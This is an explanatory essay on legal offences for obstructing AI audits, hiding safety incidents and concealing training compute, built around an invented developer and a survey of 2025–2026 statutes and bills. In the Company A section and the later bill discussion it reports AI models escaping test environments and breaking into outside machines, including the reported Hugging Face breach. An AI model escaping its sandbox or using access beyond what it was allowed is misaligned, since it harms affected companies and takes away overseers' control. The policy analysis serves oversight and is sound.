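# Criminal offences for obstructing AI audits, hiding incidents and concealing compute

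## What is an offence against AI oversight?

An offence against AI oversight, or oversight offence, is the crime of defeating the inspection of an AI developer, or the reporting that the developer owes to a public authority, whether or not harm follows. A company that shreds the files an inspector is coming to read commits such an offence even if nobody learns what the files contained. The prosecutor does not have to prove the underlying violation, which is the breach or dangerous act being concealed. Tax, banking and environmental law have long contained crimes of this kind. They have become an issue for AI because governments have begun to impose inspection and reporting duties on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models above a size set by law.

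### Compute, audits and incident reports

Developers train a model by running a vast number of additions and multiplications on specialised chips. Each round of arithmetic slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. The total number of operations is the model's training compute, which laws usually use to measure a model's size. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, gives several reasons for using this measure. Frontier models need compute, and the amount they use has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Engineers can count it, whereas many other properties of a model are hard to verify even for its developers. The data centres that supply it are large physical objects, which makes them easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Few companies have enough compute to train frontier models, and a single manufacturer,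 TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

A compute threshold makes legal duties depend on this number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives companies above that value more scrutiny than those below. The European Union uses 10^25 operations, while the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a bill from July 2026, both use 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. Both American texts count the original training run together with later rounds of training on the same model, so a developer cannot restart the count by stopping training and starting again.

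Training compute is a crude measure. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats it as a useful first filter for models that deserve a closer look, but notes that it leaves out the computing power a model uses after training, when it answers questions or carries out tasks. Enforcement is harder still because developers report the figure themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares several regimes, including the EU's, and finds that none has an independent technical means of checking that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. Checking by hand will not get easier as the number of large models grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2028.

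An audit is an examination of a developer's models, records or practices by someone outside the company, whether a public inspector or a private firm. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone cannot replace audits, because many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and because companies in other industries have a poor record of assessing themselves. They want auditors to interview staff and to see model internals, training processes, the allocation of compute and governance records. They also grade audits on a scale of four assurance levels. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the top of the scale, and they judge the upper two levels not yet feasible. Any audit a government could order today therefore depends to some degree on the company's honesty.

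An incident report is a notice to a public authority that a defined safety or security event has occurred, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model. In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The California Legislature reasoned that public authorities need prompt notice of emerging risks to respond to them. Bommasani and colleagues add that reports let a regulator learn of dangers it had not thought to list in advance. They also warn that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, citing evidence on the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

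It is still unclear how much any of these measures lowers the risk of a catastrophe. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, call the effectiveness of the various legal and policy measures uncertain, and surveyed 24 experts because better evidence was lacking. Governments still rely on these measures because, without them, an authority knows only what a developer chooses to publish about its frontier model.

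### Where liability for harm falls short

The law usually responds to dangerous activity with liability. Whoever causes harm pays for it, and the prospect of paying makes people careful. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) describes when this works less well than rules imposed in advance, such as when the injurer might be unable to pay in full or might never be sued. With advanced AI, liability can fail in four ways.

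Courts award damages for injuries, so if a developer loses control of a model and no one is hurt, no one has a claim. The law should be able to act before a catastrophe occurs. California's statute defines catastrophic risk by events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than a billion dollars of property, and waiting for an event of that size would be too late.

Sometimes harm has occurred but nobody can prove what caused it. If a criminal uses a model's advice in an attack, the victim has to trace the injury back through the attacker to one developer's product, and models may answer the same question differently on different days. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds the basic questions of attribution and compensation unsettled, especially for harm that crosses borders. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would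 ease the plaintiff's task with a malfunction doctrine borrowed from product liability, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed. That would help a plaintiff who knows which model failed but cannot prove the fault behind it, though it would do little for one who cannot show that a model was involved.

Criminal charges for the harm itself face similar problems. An article for practitioners on the legal news site Mondaq describes Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives knew of the design flaw and left it in place to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

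The developer may also have deleted the evidence. It keeps the training logs, test results and internal messages on its own machines, and by deleting them it can defeat a claim it would otherwise have lost. In a civil case, a judge may let the jury assume that the missing records were damaging, but this partial remedy requires that someone has already sued and knows there was something to delete. Liability alone therefore gives a careless company a reason to keep poor records.

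Finally, the loss may exceed anything the company could pay. Such a company is called judgment-proof. Liability beyond its assets costs it nothing extra, so the threat of liability deters it too little. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tested whether AI companies could survive a sudden bill of $20 billion, about as much as insurers could feasibly cover. Based on finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would have survived, but many start-ups would not. The largest start-ups have grown a great deal since, and Trout concluded even then that other pressures, such as the race for market share, may distort safety decisions as much or more. But the $20 billion figure reflects what insurers could cover, and a disaster on the scale of a pandemic costs trillions, which no developer could pay.

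### The family of offences

An oversight offence avoids these difficulties by moving the crime to an earlier point. The prosecutor proves that an audit was due, that the logs existed and that the company deleted them to keep the auditors from reading them. None of this requires an injury. There are six main ways to defeat oversight:

- Refusal of access. The company turns inspectors away, withholds passwords, or delays until the visit is pointless.
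- Deception. The company lets the auditors in and misleads them, for instance by giving them a tamer version of the model than the one its own staff use.
- Destruction of records. This includes altering them, and it can happen long before an inspector arrives.
- False reporting. The company files a report, and the compute figure or the account of a test in it is untrue or leaves out what matters.
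- Failure to report. The company files nothing. This is an omission, and the criminal law punishes omissions only where there was a duty to act, so the definition of the duty carries most of the weight.
- Arranging one's affairs to stay under a threshold. A developer splits one training effort among several subsidiaries, or describes it as several unrelated models.

Lawyers use "obstruction" to mean refusing, delaying, deceiving or otherwise impeding someone who is exercising a lawful power to inspect or investigate. It often includes destroying evidence.

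Staying under a compute threshold is the hard case, because much of it is innocent. The law allows a company to train a smaller model to avoid the paperwork. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques, drawn from work by Pistillo and Villalobos, that can produce frontier capabilities with less training compute than the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model (training it further on narrower material), reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of computing power when the model runs. Engineers have good reasons to do all of these. Where a law counts only training compute, a developer that uses more compute to run the model has hidden nothing. Staying under the threshold is criminal when the developer misdescribes what it did, or when the arrangement's only purpose is to keep compute from being counted, a purpose that is difficult to prove.

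### Crimes and civil penalties

A crime normally has two parts, conduct and a mental state. The conduct is an act, or a failure to act where there is a duty to do so. The mental state is what the accused must have intended, known or disregarded. According to an article on Mondaq, most ordinary criminal statutes in the United States require that the accused acted knowingly, meaning aware of the relevant facts. Some regulatory crimes require wilfulness, which adds an intention to do something the law forbids. Recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk, is a lower standard. A person who deliberately avoids learning the facts (wilful blindness) may be treated as knowing them.

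An engineer whose script deletes old logs every 90 days does the same physical act as one who deletes them just before an audit. If the offence doesn't require harm, the mental state is nearly the only difference between them, so legislators who drop the harm requirement usually have to be stricter about intention. Defences also help separate innocent conduct from criminal conduct. An accused who did what the offence describes may still avoid conviction by showing a lawful excuse, such as a court order to delete personal data. California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which carries a civil penalty, exempts statements that the developer made reasonably and in good faith.

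A civil penalty is a fine imposed without a criminal conviction. A criminal court convicts only if it is sure beyond reasonable doubt, whereas an authority seeking a civil penalty generally has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. If the evidence makes it about 70% likely that a company deleted its logs to hide a training run, the civil case succeeds and the prosecution fails. The sanctions also differ, but less for companies, which cannot be imprisoned and may face a civil penalty larger than a criminal fine. The difference is greater for managers, who can be sent to prison only if they are convicted. A conviction also carries the stigma of a public finding of wrongdoing, which stays with a manager who changes jobs, unlike a fine on the employer.

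Legislators can use both civil penalties and criminal offences in one statute. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of the duties on audits and incident reports. The bill reserves criminal punishment for wilful violations of an emergency order to suspend or restrict a dangerous model. A developer that hides an incident would therefore face only civil penalties, even if the incident would have led to such an order.

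### Company A

Company A, an invented frontier developer, is subject to a law that counts all the training of a model towards a threshold of 10^26 operations, lets a public authority send in auditors, and requires reports of safety incidents. The company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations. Some months later it resumes training the same model and uses another 5 × 10^25. Neither run reaches the threshold alone, but together they total 1.2 × 10^26. Company A reports only the first run. The authority then announces an audit to check the reported figure, and the company wipes the logs of the second run before the auditors arrive.

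The company also told no one about an incident in which the model left its closed test environment and reached computers outside. Staff shut the model down. Nobody is ever shown to have been injured.

An incident of this kind has already happened. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that two models under test had escaped and hacked another company. The target was Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines between July 11 and 13 and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day and informed the public on July 21. Company A also detected what its model had done, but did not disclose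 it.

The state first needs a reason to punish Company A, since nobody can point to a victim. It then needs a law that covers what the company did. The AI statutes and bills of 2025 and 2026 may cover the false figure or the silence. Where they do not, a prosecutor might try general criminal laws against making false statements and destroying evidence. The penalty has to be heavy enough to matter to a company that expects large profits from the model and doubts that anyone will discover the second run. Companies in other regulated industries have done similar things, and what happened to them is some guide to how Company A would behave.

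Company A could also raise narrower defences based on the wording of each offence. It may say that it clears old logs every quarter, or that it deleted them before it received formal notice of the audit. It may claim that the second run produced a new model, or that an engineer made a mistake adding up the operations. It could point out that California's definition counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, a condition that the U.S. House of Representatives bill leaves out. It could also object that a duty to report forces it to supply evidence against itself.

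The prosecutor must then decide whether to charge the company, the manager who ordered the deletion, or perhaps an auditor who noticed the gap in the logs and signed anyway. The prosecutor must also prove that the second run took place, using whatever evidence survives, such as electricity bills, invoices for chips and the memories of staff who may have left. Even a conviction would not show whether the threat of prosecution leads other developers to report the true figure or to hide a second run more carefully.

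## Why punish evasion when no harm can be shown?

Courts already convict people who have hurt nobody. A gunman who shoots at a rival and misses is guilty of attempted murder, even if the rival never hears the shot. A prosecutor who wants to charge Company A without showing that it harmed anyone would therefore start with the law of attempt.

### Attempts, including impossible ones

A person attempts a crime by intending to commit it and going far enough towards it. Legal systems disagree about how far is enough. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), which the institute adopted in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, requires a "substantial step". The step must be part of a course of conduct planned to end in the crime, according to the text in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Part I. Criminal Attempt* uses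 the same test and counts a step only if it strongly corroborates the accused's criminal intent. In England and Wales, the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory".

Suppose a manager at Company A writes a false list of training runs for the auditors and saves it on a laptop. An American prosecutor could argue that this is a substantial step towards the offence, because it is hard to think of an honest reason to write one. An English court might treat it as preparation until the manager sends the list.

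Neither test would allow a charge of attempting a catastrophe. For an attempt to commit a crime defined by its result, the Model Penal Code requires that the accused acted with the purpose of causing that result or believed that their conduct would cause it. Company A wanted to sell a model and avoid an inspection, and it did not expect anyone to die. Its managers may have been reckless, but recklessness does not meet this requirement.

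Suppose the company's attempt to deceive the auditors fails because the electricity supplier has already given the authority the company's meter readings, and the auditors know about the second run before they arrive. The manager hands over the false list and nobody believes it. If deceiving an auditor is a crime, handing over the list is an attempt to commit it, even though the deception could not have succeeded.

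The leading English authority on hopeless attempts is the House of Lords' *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986). Shivpuri had agreed, for £1,000, to receive a suitcase of smuggled drugs and pass on the contents. When customs officers caught him, he confessed that he had believed the packages held heroin or cannabis. Scientists analysed the powder and found that it was snuff or a similar harmless vegetable matter. The Lords upheld his convictions for attempt, because the 1981 Act requires courts to judge an accused on the facts as he believed them to be.

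To reach that result, the judges had to overrule their decision of the year before, *Anderton v Ryan*, in which they had acquitted a woman who bought a video recorder in the mistaken belief that it was stolen. Lord Bridge, who had written one of the majority opinions in that case, now said he had been wrong to rely on her purchase being "objectively innocent". Every failed attempt is innocent in that sense, he said, and only the intention makes it a crime. A man who stabs a bolster has attempted murder only if he thinks it is his sleeping enemy. Lord Hailsham added that Shivpuri intended throughout to "evade and defeat" the customs authorities, just as Company A intended to evade and defeat auditors.

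The rule could produce some odd convictions. If Company A had miscounted, and its two runs actually came to 9 × 10^25 operations, it would have had nothing to report. A manager who filed a false figure because she believed the total was over the threshold would still be guilty of attempting to conceal a reportable run. A manager who knew the true total but filed a false figure because she thought the threshold was 10^25 would not be guilty, because the Act covers mistakes about facts and the reporting duty she meant to evade does not exist.

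However, a prosecutor can charge someone with attempting to deceive an auditor only if deceiving an auditor is itself an offence, so the legislature still has to explain why it should be one. In England the offence must also be indictable, which broadly means serious enough for a jury trial. If the legislature created only a minor offence, attempting it would not be a crime unless the statute said so.

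### Creating a risk

One explanation is that concealment puts people in danger. Under section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, a person commits a misdemeanour by recklessly doing something that places, or may place, someone else in danger of death or serious bodily injury. This endangerment offence doesn't require anyone to be hurt. R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, distinguishes endangerment from attack in *Answering for Crime* (2007). An attacker aims at harm, whereas Company A looks more like a driver who overtakes on a blind bend, hoping to arrive safely but risking other people's lives.

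But suppose Company A's hidden model never left its test environment. Investigators recover a copy of the weights, test it for months, and find nothing it could do to seriously hurt anyone. It is then hard to say whom Company A endangered.

Deleting the logs removed a chance of finding a fault but did not change the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in 100 of this size has a dangerous fault, and that an audit finds and fixes half of these faults. The chance that a dangerous fault survives is then 0.5% with an audit and 1% without one, so deleting the logs added half a percentage point. That may be a serious risk if the result could be a catastrophe. But nobody knows the real figures, and the tests have now shown that this model was one of the harmless 99, so a jury asked to find danger beyond reasonable doubt would have good reason to acquit.

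A law can presume danger so that prosecutors don't have to prove it in each case. Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code presumes danger and recklessness when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, whether or not he believed it was loaded. A legislature could likewise presume danger from any unreported training run above the compute threshold. But the presumption about guns rests on long experience of what guns do, and there is no such experience with models trained using more than 10^26 operations.

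The law could also leave danger out of the definition, as it does with speed limits. Duff considers a skilful driver who speeds on an empty road and protests that nobody was at risk. He replies that the limit exists because drivers are poor judges of their own safety, and that a driver who exempts himself claims a privilege he would not allow others. This reasoning fits the case of the safe model better. Company A was right that its model was harmless, but the law had given that judgement to somebody else. The complaint against the company is then mostly that it disregarded a shared rule.

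### Harms that depend on later events

A. P. Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), discuss conduct that leads to harm only if something else happens later, often another person's bad choice. They think a ban on such conduct is justified only if it would prevent harm and it is fair to hold the person responsible for what follows. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife makes a stabbing possible, but if the customer stabs someone, the shopkeeper is not responsible unless he encouraged the stabbing or otherwise involved himself in it.

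Much of the feared harm from AI involves other people's choices to misuse it. If a terrorist used Company A's hidden model to plan an attack, the company would have made the attack easier without endorsing it. An argument for punishment based on misuse is therefore weak even when the misuse occurs, and it does not apply to a safe model that nobody misused.

The argument is stronger for harms that accumulate, which Simester and von Hirsch also discuss. A household that tips its waste into a river does no measurable damage by itself, but a thousand households doing so will ruin the river. Similarly, one hidden run leaves a single gap in the authority's knowledge of the industry. If most developers hide runs, the authority no longer knows which models to inspect. Company A contributes to this damage whether or not its own model is dangerous.

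This argument usually justifies only a small penalty, because each person's share is tiny. That weakness matters less here, because if only 81 models are above the threshold by the end of 2028, as forecast, each hidden model would be more than 1% of the total.

### The wrong of defeating an inquiry

The remaining justification rests on the moral wrong of the obstruction itself, rather than on risk or accumulation. Stuart Green, a criminal law scholar who has written about what he calls cover-up crimes, takes this approach. On this view, the public has set up a lawful procedure for finding something out, and someone who destroys the evidence takes away the public's power to find it out. Many countries already apply similar reasoning to drivers, who commit an offence by refusing a breath test whether or not they are drunk.

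This account applies easily to the case of the safe model. The authority was entitled to learn how much compute Company A had used, and the company made sure that it could not. The later tests show that the authority would have found nothing alarming, but the company had still prevented it from making its own decision and left the public to rely on luck.

This argument assumes that the authority was entitled to the information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* notes that such theories rest on some conception of the proper relationship between a state and its citizens. If a legislature has given inspectors no power to see a company's training logs, the company wrongs nobody by withholding them. Lying to a journalist about compute may be bad, but it doesn't obstruct a lawful inquiry.

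The account also does not explain how to judge the seriousness of the wrong. Hiding a frontier training run and hiding a late fire-safety certificate both defeat an inspection, but few people would punish them alike. The sensible measure is the harm the inspection was meant to prevent. A court can apply that measure without knowing whether the hidden model was dangerous, so Company A would face the same range of sentences whatever the later tests revealed. Green also takes the instinct for self-preservation seriously, since it makes covering up one's own misconduct more understandable than covering up someone else's. That may be a reason for some leniency towards a frightened engineer, but it is a weaker reason when the offender is a company that had time to take legal advice.

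This is the only justification that fully explains a conviction when the model was safe. The arguments from risk and accumulation still help explain why an AI authority should have these powers and why defeating them should carry more than a small fine. Whether a conviction would also deter other developers depends on the size of the penalty and the odds of detection.

### Too many crimes

Douglas Husak argues in *Overcriminalization* (2008) that American legislatures have created far more crimes than they can justify, and that anyone who proposes another should have to defend it. He is suspicious of offences that punish risk before any harm occurs, and of what he calls ancillary offences, which stand in for a main crime that prosecutors cannot prove. An oversight offence can look like both.

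Husak would accept a crime of risk prevention only if it met four conditions. The risk must be substantial, and the ban must reduce it. The state must be entitled to punish someone who deliberately causes the feared harm, which nobody disputes in the case of a catastrophe. Finally, the accused must be to some degree culpable for the risk of that harm, not merely for breaking a rule.

Company A's case is weak on most of these. Nobody can say how large the risk from its model was. There is little evidence that audits and incident reports prevent catastrophes, as Romanosky and colleagues acknowledged. A manager who sincerely believed the model was harmless, and hid the second run to keep its methods from competitors, may not be culpable for any danger.

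A defender of the offence can reply that the company deserves punishment for deceiving the authority, so conditions designed for crimes of risk do not apply. I find this reply hard to answer if the inquiry itself was justified, but the same reasoning would allow a legislature to criminalise every wrong entry on every form.

Husak's objection is therefore a reason to draft the offence narrowly. It should cover only duties that guard against grave harm, and only facts that matter to those duties, leaving lesser breaches to civil penalties. It should also require that the accused knew what he was doing. Podgor (2018), in *White Collar Shortcuts*, complains that Congress is quick to pass new statutes against white-collar crime and often leaves out any mental state requirement. A criminal charge should fail if Company A's false figure came from an engineer's mistake in adding up the operations.

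Frontier developers are few and employ lawyers, so they are less likely than ordinary people to stumble into a crime they have never heard of. That part of the usual complaint about overcriminalisation therefore has less force here. An engineer who runs a deletion script on a manager's orders may be closer to the ordinary person, which is another reason to require proof that the defendant acted knowingly.

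### Prosecution by pretext

A process crime is an offence against the justice system itself, such as perjury or obstruction. Open Casebook's *Selected obstruction statutes* attributes the frequency of obstruction charges partly to broad definitions and partly to people's nearly universal tendency to conceal wrongdoing. Erin Murphy, in *Manufacturing Crime* (2009), describes why such charges tempt a prosecutor whose underlying case is weak: they are easy to prove, they carry heavy penalties, and most people agree that lying to a court is wrong. A prosecutor can also help to produce the crime, since every summons or demand for documents gives someone another chance to lie or leave something out. Murphy thinks the case for punishment is firm when someone kills a witness but much weaker when someone only discourages a witness from volunteering information.

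If officials at an AI authority suspected that Company A's model was dangerous but could not prove it, they could misuse their powers by demanding logs until the company gave a wrong answer. A developer with millions of log files will eventually give one. The best protection is to punish a false answer only if the company knew it was false and it concerned something relevant to the inspection, and to let the company correct an answer before the authority has relied on it.

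In *Al Capone's Revenge*, Richman and Stuntz (2005) worry less about the defendant. Their main example is Capone, the Chicago gangster whom federal prosecutors convicted of tax offences in 1931 because his murders and bootlegging were hard to prove. They also discuss Martha Stewart, the American businesswoman whom investigators caught lying during an inquiry into possible insider trading. They think charging such people with the lesser crime can be fair. The state cannot afford to prosecute every tax cheat or liar, and choosing those it already suspects of something worse saves money and lowers the risk of punishing someone wholly innocent.

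They argue that the harm falls on everyone else. Voters learn from a murder conviction that a murder took place and that the police solved it. Other gangsters learned from Capone's conviction to avoid publicity and at least pretend to pay their taxes. The Justice Department later had the same problem when it charged terrorism suspects with immigration and similar offences. It wanted credit for locking up terrorists but had never proved in court that they were terrorists. An AI authority that boasted of stopping dangerous models but had won convictions only for misreporting would be no more believable.

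This is a serious objection to using an oversight offence as a substitute for proof that a model was dangerous. It has less force when the authority's real concern is the concealment. Company A's deleted logs are the reason nobody could check its model, whereas Capone's unpaid taxes had little to do with his murders. Other developers would learn from a conviction that they must report their runs and keep their records, which is the message the legislature intended. The authority would have to describe the case as one about concealment, without hinting that it had averted a disaster.

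Frontier developers are famous, like Capone and Stewart, and officials may be tempted to single out a company they dislike. But an authority that supervises only a few companies can investigate every serious breach, which a tax office cannot do. Richman and Stuntz would limit the crimes and the sentences rather than police prosecutors' motives, partly because the threat of a very long sentence can push a defendant to plead guilty to a charge that a jury might have rejected.

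Seymour, Peikin and Caffarone (2008), in *Prosecution of Process Crimes*, defend these prosecutions but suggest a further limit. They oppose charges for conduct too loosely connected to an official proceeding, and object to prosecutors stretching obstruction law to cover false statements in a company's internal investigation. For AI, this means the offence should cover only audits that a law requires or an authority orders. If an engineer misleads the company's own compliance team, or a consultant it hired for advice, the company should deal with it, not the criminal courts. Applied strictly, the same limit would let a developer delete everything the day before it received notice of an audit. A standing duty to keep training logs closes that gap, because deleting them would breach the duty even before notice arrived.

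### Intervening too early

Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept in *Preventive Justice* (2014) that the state has a duty to protect people from harm, but they want limits on preventive offences because almost any restriction can be presented as protection. People are responsible agents who may change their minds about a plan, and punishing them early leaves them less opportunity to do so. Preventive offences also tend to be vaguely defined and to carry sentences based more on the feared disaster than on what the accused did.

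Company A has gone well beyond planning. It has filed a false figure and destroyed the logs, and either act alone defeats the inspection. The objection is stronger against a law that would punish a developer merely for discussing how to stay under a threshold, or for owning software that could delete logs. A legislature should not criminalise such conduct unless it amounts to an attempt.

Ashworth and Zedner's concern about sentences also has some merit. A manager who hid a safe model should not receive the sentence for mass killing just because a different model might have killed thousands. The maximum sentence can reflect the importance of the inspection, but a prosecutor who wants punishment for deaths, or for deliberately exposing people to danger, should have to charge and prove those offences separately.

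It is easier to allow for a change of mind. The Model Penal Code gives a defence to someone who voluntarily and completely abandons an attempt, and a legislature could extend the idea to a developer that corrects a false report before learning of any suspicion. Company A could have sent the authority the true figure at any time before the audit was announced, and the authority would then have known what it was entitled to know. The defence would not help the company once it had wiped the only copy of the logs, because it could no longer restore the evidence for the auditors.

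## What do AI laws and bills already punish?

As of December 2026, a frontier developer that lies to an AI regulator in California or the European Union risks a civil penalty or an administrative fine, but the AI laws themselves carry no prison terms for its managers. Several bills include prison terms, mostly for people who build a forbidden system or defy an order to stop. The main exception is a British draft that would imprison people for hiding information.

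### Laws in force

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report a critical safety incident, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own published safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

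The statute covers little of what Company A did. It uses compute to determine which companies have duties but does not require developers to report how much they used, so hiding the second run is a way to escape the statute rather than a separate violation. If the attorney general found out about the run, the state could seek penalties for anything Company A should have published about the model but didn't. Company A also had no auditors to obstruct, because the legislature dropped an audit requirement before it passed the bill. And since the model's escape injured nobody, Company A could argue that it had no loss of control to report.

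The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) comes closer. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations, which Company A exceeded with its first run alone. The developer must also keep technical documentation that includes the compute used in training. Article 91 lets the Commission demand this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model and ask for access to it, including its source code.

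Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses a request for information, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or withholds access to the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. If Company A gave it the false compute figure in reply to a request, the case would be fairly simple. The Commission would not have to prove intent to deceive, because negligence is enough, so even an engineer's careless addition could lead to a fine.

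The wiped logs would be harder to punish because the Act does not expressly forbid a developer to destroy records before the Commission asks for them. The Commission would have to argue that Company A failed to keep the required documentation or gave an incomplete answer. The Act may not cover the unreported escape. Developers of the largest models must report serious incidents without undue delay, but the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property.

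Article 99(5) sets a maximum fine of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher, for companies that give false or incomplete information to national authorities or to the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices. The maximum is 3% or €15 million for most of the violations that such a lie might hide, so a company may be fined less for lying than for the violation itself.

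### Laws that do not yet fully apply

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the act requires safety disclosures and incident reports, much as California does, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

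Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast, it is the first American state to require independent audits of a developer's compliance with its own frontier safeguards. The audits are annual and begin in 2028. Until then, Company A faces no compulsory frontier safety audit under state AI law that it could obstruct. A company that refuses an outside examiner today is usually declining a voluntary arrangement, and no legislature has made that refusal unlawful.

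### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would create nationwide audit duties that depend on the size of the company as well as the model. A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years would have to hire an independent auditor every year. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a government-licensed verification organisation to report at least every six months on whether their safety measures are adequate. Both the auditor and the verification organisation would be entitled to timely access to records, staff and systems.

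A developer that kept an auditor out for 90 days could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, or $90 million in total. The government would not have to prove any particular mental state.

Under the bill, the standard and penalty for a false statement depend on where it appears. In the report that a developer publishes with a new model, a false statement is a violation only if the developer made it knowingly, and reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. When the largest developers respond to a verification organisation's findings, any material misrepresentation or omission is a violation. Either violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day, compared with $10,000 a day for false information in a developer's annual registration. Neither the registration nor the published report has to include training compute, so Company A's false figure would go unpunished under this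 bill, much as it does in California.

The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has occurred. A loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt, so the developer could not lawfully stay silent about the escape. If the developer is one of the largest, the government could also order an extra assessment after such an incident.

The bill's only prison term is for violating an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce could issue to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully violates such an order, or wilfully directs or induces someone else to do so, would face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The civil penalty for the same breach is up to $10 million a day, so the criminal fine would do little more to deter a company, but the prison term could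 deter its executives.

Suppose the Secretary orders Company A to stop training its model, and an executive tells the engineers to continue under another project name. The prosecutor would have to prove the order and the wilful breach, but apparently not that the model was dangerous, because the bill bars anyone from contesting the validity of a final order in an enforcement action. A developer would have to challenge the order in a separate case. The offence is disobeying the order, so it would apply to the executive only because the training itself had become unlawful, whether or not the executive hid it.

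The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, contains no criminal penalties. It covers companies that offer others access to a system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical means to shut the system down. They would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of them. After an incident, the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, and the department would verify compliance by audit or inspection.

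Most violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the rules on emergency orders up to $20 million. The department would have to consider whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily, though the bill sets no fixed discount for doing so. A minor violation or technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovery.

The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the disclosure spurred lawmakers to push for mandatory incident reports. Yet the bill excludes incidents that occur in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that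 the Hugging Face breach began in such a test, with an unreleased model. Company A's model also escaped from a test environment, so its lawyers would probably claim the same exclusion. The government could reply that the test ended when the model reached outside computers.

The harshest federal proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would prohibit AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes prison terms of up to 20 years for people who attempt to violate or "circumvent" the pause or the prohibitions. Companies would face a "corporate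 death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The word "circumvent" means that concealment can be part of the crime. If Company A hid its second run so that it could keep training during the pause, a prosecutor could describe the false report as part of an attempt to get around the ban, even if the company had not come close to building a superintelligence. But a developer that obeyed the pause and misreported a run from the previous year would not have circumvented anything. The 20-year term would cover a lie to the new agency only if the lie served to evade the ban or the pause.

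### The British draft

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law for the United Kingdom from May 2026, deals directly with concealment. ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence. A bill followed in September, and its wording may differ from the draft's.

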